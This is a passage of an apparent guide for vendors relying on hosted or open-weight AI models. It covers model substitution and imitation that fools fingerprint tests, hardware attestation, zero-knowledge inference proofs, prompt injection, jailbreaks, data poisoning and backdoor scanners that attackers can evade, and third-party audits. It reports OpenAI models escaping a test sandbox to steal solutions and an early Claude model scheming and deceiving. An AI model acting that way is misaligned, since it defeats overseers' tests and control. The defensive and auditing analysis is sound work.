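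A third trick a seller can use is to recognise tests, sending well-known benchmark questions or "What model are you?" to the real model and everything else to the cheap one. The vendor's private test emails are harder to recognise, especially if the vendor spreads them among real emails instead of sending one email 100 times in a row.

Finally, the seller can train the substitute to imitate the model it replaces. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, fine-tuned small open-weight models on a larger model's answers to the kinds of questions auditors ask. They also trained each small model on its own most convincing answers. They assumed the seller knew the auditor's method but not the exact questions.

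A 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma then passed as the 7-billion version 95% of the time on the recognition method that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used, while the real 7-billion model passed only 92% of the time. Imitations passed Gao and colleagues' test less often, between 23% and 60% of the time across three pairs of models. Imitating a model from a different family rarely fooled the recognition method, but it fooled a classifier of writing style more than 95% of the time. These were small models, and nobody knows how well imitation would work with a leading one.

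After the training, the small Gemma had the larger model's style but not its ability. It solved 8.7% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 49.6% for the larger model. A vendor that tests its own hard cases, such as an email about three orders and a partial refund, may catch a substitute that passes a fingerprint test. If the substitute handles those cases equally well, the vendor is overpaying, but its customers may not notice.

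### Attestation by secure hardware

A provider that wants to be checked can give much better evidence than replies. One way is to run the model inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor that also makes attested training possible. For the support assistant, a typical exchange would go like this:

1. The provider loads the weights and the serving software into the sealed environment, and the hardware or trusted startup code hashes them.
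2. The vendor's software sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes, the random number and an encryption key that exists only inside the sealed environment.
4. The vendor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the hashes against the values it expects.
5. The vendor encrypts the customer's email with that key, so only the attested software can read it.

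This shows that the request went to software and weights with particular hashes. With an open-weight model, the vendor can calculate the expected hash from the published file. With a closed model, it has to get the expected hash from the provider or from an auditor who has examined the weights. Without their help, the vendor can still check whether the hash has changed since last week, which is stronger evidence of whether the model has changed than any test of its replies.

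Attestation wouldn't show that the software works. In August 2025 the vendor might have seen the software's hash change when Anthropic deployed its new code, but couldn't have detected the compiler bug from it. Providers also update their software often, and unless someone trustworthy has reviewed each version, the vendor learns only that the software has changed.

The vendor still has to trust the chip maker, the seal, and whoever vouches for the expected hashes. The slowdown appears modest. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia processor with and without the protection. Under 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 2.88% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to produce the first token. They didn't test a leading model spread over many chips.

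If a vendor buys through a reseller, the provider could sign each response together with the request and the model's name, so that the vendor could detect any change the reseller made. This requires trust in the provider but no special hardware.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. It works roughly as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them.
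2. It runs the model on the vendor's request and expresses every step of the calculation as equations.
3. It generates a proof that the output satisfies the equations for the committed weights.
4. The vendor checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model and reveals nothing about the weights.

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced this output from this input using the stated calculation. Unlike attestation, it would also expose a calculation error such as the compiler bug, as long as the equations describe the correct procedure, including the random choice of tokens. The vendor has to trust the cryptography, the software that checks the proof, and the provider's claim that the committed weights are those of the advertised model.

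Proving every response this way takes too much computation for a busy product. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, zkLLM takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At five minutes per proof, a million requests a day would require about 3,500 machines running around the clock. Faster methods such as TOPLOC, which compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, also need the provider's cooperation.

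None of the major closed providers appears to offer vendors either kind of proof with its ordinary API. Cai and colleagues identified provider adoption as the main barrier to attestation. A large vendor could ask for attestation in its contract, and signed responses would be a smaller request.

### Why the right model may still be unsafe

A proof of identity doesn't show that the model is safe. If someone poisoned the training data so that an odd phrase triggers refunds, the poisoned weights are the genuine ones. They match their hash, pass every comparison with last week's model and produce valid proofs. A model vulnerable to prompt injection can pass the same checks.

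Attestation could help against a backdoor in the provider's server code that checks for a secret signature, but not against a backdoor in the weights. If the hash covers all of the server code and independent reviewers have read it, the provider can't add the check without changing the hash.

A vendor can rely on earlier test results and reviews for longer if it knows the model hasn't changed. If the support assistant passed a test on 3,000 old emails in March, that result still applies in June only if the model and the software around it are the same. When a comparison shows a change, the vendor should rerun its tests and restart the count of clean weekly reviews. It can hold refunds for a person's approval until the tests are done.

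## Fixes, restrictions and shutdowns decided by the provider, and the open-weight alternative

Suppose the vendor's tests show that when an email includes a forged earlier message in which the shop promises a refund, the support assistant's model often treats it as genuine and requests the payment. If the fault were in the open-source library that unpacks attachments, one of the vendor's programmers could fix the code and install it that afternoon, even if the library's maintainers never replied. With a closed model, the vendor can only report the weakness to the provider, work around it in its own software, or move to a different model.

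### Reporting a flaw, working around it or switching

Reporting a flaw to the provider may achieve little, because the provider decides whether it matters. Further training doesn't reliably remove a model's weaknesses, so even a willing provider may leave the flaw until its next model. Providers also have to put the most dangerous flaws first. In summer 2026 Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A forged message that wins a $34 refund is a minor problem by the first two standards, though it may matter more to the shop.

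A workaround is usually quicker. The vendor's code can remove quoted messages before passing the email to the model, or check the shop's records for any promise of a refund. This protects only the vendor's product, so other products on the same model stay vulnerable until their vendors notice the problem too.

The provider can protect all its customers at once by changing a filter or replacing the model. They don't have to install anything, unlike the server operators who each had to patch Heartbleed. Nobody can do this for weights that people have already downloaded. Zingg and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better output filter but can't make anyone run it.

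Switching to another model takes the most work, because the vendor has to repeat its tests and may find the same weakness in the new model. Sometimes the vendor has to switch even though nothing is wrong with the current model.

### Retired models

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Previews may get only two weeks. It can act faster if safety or legal compliance requires it. The version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, about 16 months later.

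OpenAI gave less notice for GPT-4.1. It announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut the model down three months later, on January 14, 2027, and does not explain the shorter period on its page. Fine-tuned versions shut down with the base model, so a vendor that trains one just before OpenAI stops new fine-tuning jobs on January 6 will have it for about a week. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but a vendor without such an agreement has to plan now for a replacement that isn't fine-tuned.

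An open-source library abandoned by its maintainers stops receiving patches but still runs, and the vendor can maintain its own copy. A closed model stops working once its provider retires it. The replacement may well be better, but OpenAI recommends comparing the two models on representative requests before switching, which for the support assistant means running the whole test plan again.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

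A published retirement date at least gives the vendor time to prepare. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost two models within hours.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

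The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

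Anthropic suspected that perfect jailbreak resistance "is not currently possible for any model provider". It aimed instead to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect successful ones quickly. To do this, it required 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data, which it admitted was a real drawback in its dealings with customers. Microsoft had reportedly restricted its employees' use of the model because of Anthropic's data retention policies even before the suspension, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*. A vendor that had promised its shops not to let any outside company store their customers' emails would have had to break that promise or do without Fable 5.

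Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the best public case for the order comes from others. Anthropic had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release, and a way around Fable 5's safeguards appeared within three days of its launch. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that advertises its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". Most of the public evidence that the bypass was minor comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in saying so.

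On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services on July 1 and to the big cloud platforms soon afterwards.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. When it blocked a request, Anthropic notified the user and sent the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained about blocked questions on basic biology and tighter limits on coding.

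A vendor that had moved the support assistant to Fable 5 in the model's first days would have lost access to it for 18 full days, although neither the vendor nor its customers had done anything wrong. Its contract couldn't have prevented this, because the provider had to obey the order. The vendor could have switched to Opus 4.8 that evening only if it had already tested its prompts and tools on that model.

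The case also shows why a government or a provider might prefer hosted models. In less than three weeks Anthropic removed a disputed model from use, built a new filter and applied it to every Fable 5 customer. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, it could not have removed downloaded copies from use or applied the filter to them.

### The Hugging Face lockout

A month later, providers' safeguards hindered the model-sharing platform Hugging Face's investigation of an attack on its own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's data-processing machines, then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole attack, and their log contained more than 17,000 events.

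Hugging Face wanted to use language models to read the log, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

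Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. It added that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had together carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities, and they broke out of the test environment to steal the test's solutions from Hugging Face. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses in its products. Safeguards like these had blocked the people investigating the attack.

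OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for security work. In August, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced an access tier for approved defenders that covers incident response and malware analysis. The tier helps companies approved in advance, but a company that applies during an attack may not get an answer in time.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the obstacle was verification, because the providers could not confirm that the logs came from Hugging Face's own servers or that an authorised team was analysing them. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for such verification, suggests that proof of both could justify a narrow exception while keeping the filters for everyone else. No provider had a system for verifying this ready in July.

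The support assistant's vendor could face a smaller version of this problem. After a wave of fraud, it might want a model to sort 5,000 hostile emails, some containing malicious attachments or instructions for attacking other systems. The vendor should run a sample from past attacks through the model beforehand to check whether the provider's filters accept such material.

### One flaw in many products

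A weakness in a widely used model affects many products. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two parts of a system fail together when they use the same model. On tasks where at least one of two copies failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. A vendor that has one copy of a model check another copy's refund decisions may therefore gain little.

Using a different model reduced this association in all six comparisons. Choosing models from different companies had no measurable additional effect. One of the replacement models was weaker than the original, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a less capable one.

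Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. For a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A vendor that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

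Shared wrong answers can have innocent causes, such as a misleading question or a mistake in the answer key. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models from six companies on 41 questions, the average correlation between models' results fell from 0.43 under the original grading to 0.21 after a provisional review of the grades.

Even the lower figure makes a second model much less useful as a check. If each of two models mishandles a share p of difficult emails and their failures have a correlation of φ, both mishandle a share

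p² + φp(1 − p)

With p = 10%, independent models would both fail on 1% of the emails. A correlation of 0.21 raises this to 2.9%, and 0.43 raises it to 4.9%. The second model then fails on 29% or 49%, respectively, of the emails that the first fails on, instead of 10%. Real refund emails may give a different correlation from exam questions, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

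Mixing models still helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models made AI-written software more reliable, but by less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models by behavior instead of brand may improve on this. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their replies to the same prompts compressed together, since similar texts compress better together. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups.

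The evidence is mixed on whether attacks that work on one model also work on others. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the strategies that worked on several companies' models covered 21 of the 41 scenarios. But at least 95 attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen worked on none of the closed models.

The vendor can measure this for its own product by sending emails that fool its current model, such as 200 test emails with forged promises, to any model it is considering. If a candidate fails on 5% of hostile emails in general, and its failures are independent of the current model's, it would fail on about ten of the 200. If it fails on 80, switching will solve much less of the problem than the vendor would expect from the 5% rate.

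A second provider is more useful against outages and shutdowns. For example, the June directive didn't affect OpenAI's models. The protection isn't complete, because the same government asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at first (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

### Scanning open weights for backdoors

Besides keeping its version and its customers' emails to itself, a vendor that runs an open-weight model can search the weights for hidden behaviour. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without knowing what they do. It works in three stages:

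1. The scanner feeds the model the special markers that normally structure a conversation. Models memorise parts of their training data, and this often makes a backdoored model repeat fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor.
2. It searches the fragments for short pieces of text that might be the trigger.
3. It scores each candidate by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention to itself regardless of the rest of the prompt, and to make the output much less varied. Parts of the trigger often work too, so the scanner needn't find the exact phrase.

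The scanner only has to run the model, not train it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose triggers produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. All the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

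A backdoor that makes the support assistant request a refund may resemble the fixed-output kind, because most of the tool request is the same each time. Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well on varied outputs, such as insecure code. It may also work less well on triggers that are topics instead of phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first stage on a model with a backdoor for obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's text was related to the backdoor.

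*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another method, which calculates a score for each token from the fine-tuned weights alone, without running the model. The highest-scoring token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small models. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew which part of the weights the method used and planted the backdoor to avoid it. The backdoors the researchers checked in those cases worked as well as before.

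These scanners are most useful against attackers who are careless or don't know the method. The proofs about undetectable backdoors still hold, and a clean result is weak evidence against a backdoor from an attacker who practised against the same scanner. A positive result isn't conclusive either. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2%. About 96% of the models it flags would then be clean. AI News notes that Microsoft's scanner can't repair a model, so the main option is to discard it. A vendor can do that easily if another open-weight model would meet its needs. Neither method works through an API.

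### The risks and costs of running the model

Downloading a model brings a risk that API customers don't have. Microsoft warns that attackers can put malware in model files, so that loading the model runs their code. The vendor should download from the developer's official account, compare the file's hash with the published one, refuse any model that has to run its own scripts to load, and open new files on a machine without access to customer data.

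Attackers can also download the weights and use them to compute attacks on their own machines, where no provider will notice thousands of failed attempts. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the strongest attacker succeeded far more often against the open-weight models than against Gemini 4 Argon. Those attacks didn't use the weights, so part of the gap probably comes from how well each developer had trained its model to resist injections.

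The vendor can train its copy of an open-weight model to resist attacks, including attacks it computes from the weights. This is more than a fine-tuning API allows, but it doesn't guarantee security, because adaptive attackers have beaten models that researchers trained this way. If the vendor keeps its changes private, attackers can't practise on the exact model, although attacks developed on the original may also work on the vendor's version.

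Open-weight models are also usually less capable than the best closed ones. Forlini cites reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's Fable 5 was already stronger than Opus 4.8. Sorting refund requests probably doesn't require the most capable model. A more capable model may resist clever injections better, but Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance.

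Whether hosting an open-weight model costs less than using the API depends heavily on volume. At the prices used earlier, a request costs about 0.57 cents, so an email that needs three requests costs about 1.7 cents. Suppose a machine that can run a good open-weight model rents for $20 an hour, or $480 a day. The vendor would need to handle about 28,000 emails a day before the machine cost less than the API. A backup machine would double that number, and the vendor would also have to pay someone to maintain both machines.

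The vendor can instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. Many companies can offer the same model, so competition tends to keep prices down, and the vendor can switch if one closes or raises its prices. But the emails then go to an outside company again, and the vendor has to check the host's replies against those from its own copy of the model.

Governments can restrict open-weight models too. OpenMined reports that the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese models and that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most capable systems. A downloaded copy would keep running, but the vendor might lose access to newer versions or the right to use its existing copy.

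### Which to choose for the support assistant

| | Closed model | Open-weight model on the vendor's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a flaw | The provider may fix it for every customer; the vendor can only work around it | The vendor can retrain the model, but can't be sure that the repair worked |
| Keeping a version | For as long as the provider offers it | Indefinitely |
| Customers' emails | Go to the provider | Stay with the vendor |
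| Looking for backdoors | Tests through the API | Also scans of the weights and activations |
| Attackers' practice | Through the API, where the provider may notice | On their own machines, with the weights |
| Running the service | Included in the price | The vendor's job |

Advocates of closed models can argue that most vendors are bad at securing AI and providers are better placed to do it. A provider can watch for misuse across all its customers, update its filters every day and pay specialists to attack its models, and there is an identifiable company to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Control over access also protects people who aren't customers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites a count by the security company ThreatDown of more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as free of guardrails. People downloaded them 22 million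 times in 30 days, and nobody can recall those copies.

Advocates of open weights reply that a company shouldn't need permission to use something its business depends on. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that investigators can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. His company's business depends on open models, but its experience in July supports his point. A vendor with its own copy of a model can also rerun an incident on it a year later, whereas a closed provider may have retired its model by then.

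The support assistant's refund cap limits losses with either kind of model, so a small vendor with ordinary retail customers will probably do better with a closed model, which costs less at low volume and may resist prompt injections better. A vendor has a stronger reason to host an open-weight model itself if its customers send medical details or its contracts forbid outside storage.

A vendor that chooses a closed model should still keep an open-weight one as a backup. It needs to adapt the prompts for the backup, run the whole test plan on it and repeat both steps whenever the assistant changes. If the main model goes offline on a Friday evening, the vendor can switch to the backup and have staff approve every refund until it has checked enough of the backup's live decisions. The backup can also analyse attack logs that the provider's filters block. Renting a machine only for tests and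 emergencies costs much less than renting one all year. The vendor should practise starting it, because many other companies may want the same machines on the day a popular model goes offline.

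## Audits by outsiders with access to weights and records

A vendor that can't inspect its provider's model can read an outside auditor's findings. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor might examine the weights, search the training data and interview the provider's staff, then publish conclusions that thousands of vendors can use. A vendor that relies on those conclusions is trusting the auditor as well as the provider, so it needs to know what the auditor saw and who could edit the findings.

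### What counts as an audit

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of work. In an evaluation, someone measures how a model behaves, for example by sending it 3,000 emails and counting the wrong refunds. In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers and look for any way to get a refund they aren't owed. An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against evidence and a standard. If the provider claims to test every release for prompt injection, an auditor would read the records of those tests and rerun some of them. A certificate is a formal statement, usually issued after an audit, that a product or company met a standard, and it applies only to what that standard covers.

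*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI and 47 co-authors, reserves the term "auditing" for third-party work with "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that definition, testing a closed model only through the ordinary API isn't auditing, however useful the results may be.

Before relying on an auditor's report, the vendor should look for the following:

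- The exact version of the model, and the system prompt, filters and settings in the tests. A result obtained with the provider's filter switched on may not hold without it.
- The access the auditor had. "We found no hidden behaviour" means little from someone who could only chat with the model.
- The tests and the number of attempts, because a short run without failures proves little.
- Who paid, in money or in kind, and who could have stopped publication.
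- What the provider withheld from the auditor or cut from the report, at least in outline.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. The cost figures are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, including the model's reasoning and token probabilities, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
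| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; parts of the training data; samples of training and test logs; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; the training data; authority to examine anything | Sabotaged monitoring systems; collusion between several parties |
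| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody knows yet |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the vendor. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the provider's statements, while at AAL-2 it also repeats some of the provider's own tests, which can reveal that the provider published only its best results. The AAL-2 auditor also compares statistical signatures of the audited model and the one customers are using, which gives the vendor some evidence that it is getting the model that passed.

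An AAL-2 audit would offer little protection against careful poisoning of the training data. In the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At that rate, an auditor who read 100,000 random documents would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. At AAL-3 the auditor can search all the data, but still has to recognise a poisoned document.

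As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. One of the first examples of AAL-1 was a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, conducted the review and obtained unpublished evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. METR warned that its methods wouldn't have withstood a developer who tried to game the review. *Frontier AI Auditing* forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with the technology of the time.

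No shop-software company will spend $1 million on auditing someone else's model, but if 5,000 vendors that use the model share the cost, each pays $200. Usually the provider pays instead, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the provider happy. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Some of its co-authors also have an interest in the matter, since they work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research.

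### Examining a model without taking the weights

Providers have good reason not to hand over weights, because they could never get a leaked copy back. Hackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May. In May, they tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed, but failed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

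Researchers use the term "structured access" for arrangements that let outsiders study a model while the provider keeps the weights. For example, auditors could work at the provider's offices on its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows two other ideas from company mergers, where rivals have to inspect each other's records before a deal. A clean room is an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information. A clean team is a group of people who may see that information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Working in a clean room, a clean team could search the training data for repeated odd phrases and tell outsiders only how it searched and whether it found anything suspicious.

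With supervised queries, the auditor writes a program to run on the model's activations, and the provider's staff check the program and its output before releasing the result. This protects the weights well but lets the provider see every test in advance.

A secure enclave, which is another name for the sealed part of a processor used for attestation, can keep each side's secrets from the other. An evaluation would go roughly like this:

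1. The provider and the auditor agree on a program that runs the tests and releases only certain results, such as a score.
2. The hardware signs a statement showing that the enclave is running exactly that program.
3. The provider sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the test questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the tests, releases the score and deletes the rest.

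Because the provider never sees the auditor's questions in advance, it can't train its model to pass them. The auditor never holds the weights, and the program can also limit how much data leaves the enclave. If the weights fill a terabyte and each audit may release one megabyte, an auditor who hid pieces of the weights in the results could extract at most a millionth of them per audit.

OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using its PySyft software and enclaves on Nvidia H100 processors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the trial worked only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigation. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has to read answers, form a guess and try again, and each round releases more information about the model.

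### What outside examiners get now

Governments have some of the best access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* credits them with finding problems that developers then fixed. Developers shared their models' reasoning and internal documents in some of these tests, but very rarely gave access to weights or activations.

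One of CAISI's findings is directly relevant to products like the support assistant. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user. CAISI combined the flaws with a prompt injection and could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI found this route because it attacked the whole product, and a test of the model alone would have missed it.

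Apollo Research, a British organisation, specialises in testing whether models deceive their users or developers. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it had found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic published that advice when it released the finished model, and said it had largely fixed the problem by then. The exact version tested matters because a vendor who read only Apollo's finding would have been reading about a different version from the one released.

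METR has described its access in the most detail. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Four of them took part in a month-long study of the risk from AI agents inside their own companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no company had removed information important to the report's conclusions.

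According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but received free tokens. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

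The length of the visit and the interviews resemble those of an AAL-2 audit, but METR was answering a single question about the pace of AI research. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help competitors. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had secured the right to disclose them, and METR added a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The assessment therefore meets most of the requirements listed earlier, even though readers can't check its central judgement.

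### What a provider's own documents leave out

Most vendors will never see an audit of the model they use and will have to rely on its system card, the document a provider publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, is fairly informative about prompt injection. It shows how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts, so a vendor can compare the model with others that faced the same test.

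The vendor can't learn from a system card how the model behaves with the vendor's own system prompt, documents and refund tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that system cards often leave out details of the tests and sometimes don't name the outside evaluators.

Companies may not voluntarily disclose information that counts against them. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

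Outside reviewers have caught errors in AI developers' risk reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about the model's use. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it that the risk was very low.

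*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

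These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. But they concern catastrophic risks, so the support assistant's vendor can't learn from them how often the model obeys an instruction in a customer's email.

### Who controls the auditor's access

Providers decide who may examine them and on what terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers didn't change their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

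Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

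Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself.

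Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access and a bank can't tell its regulator to leave. But METR's review in May weakens the charge that it isn't independent enough to be useful. An auditor can report honestly even if the company it audits can withdraw its access, but a vendor can't count on that access continuing once the findings become embarrassing.

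In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such access become a legal requirement for leading AI companies. The legislation he outlines would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. If it passed, a company could no longer simply dismiss the evaluators. Much would still depend on who chose them, who paid them and whether the company could edit their reports.

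### The dismissals at OpenAI

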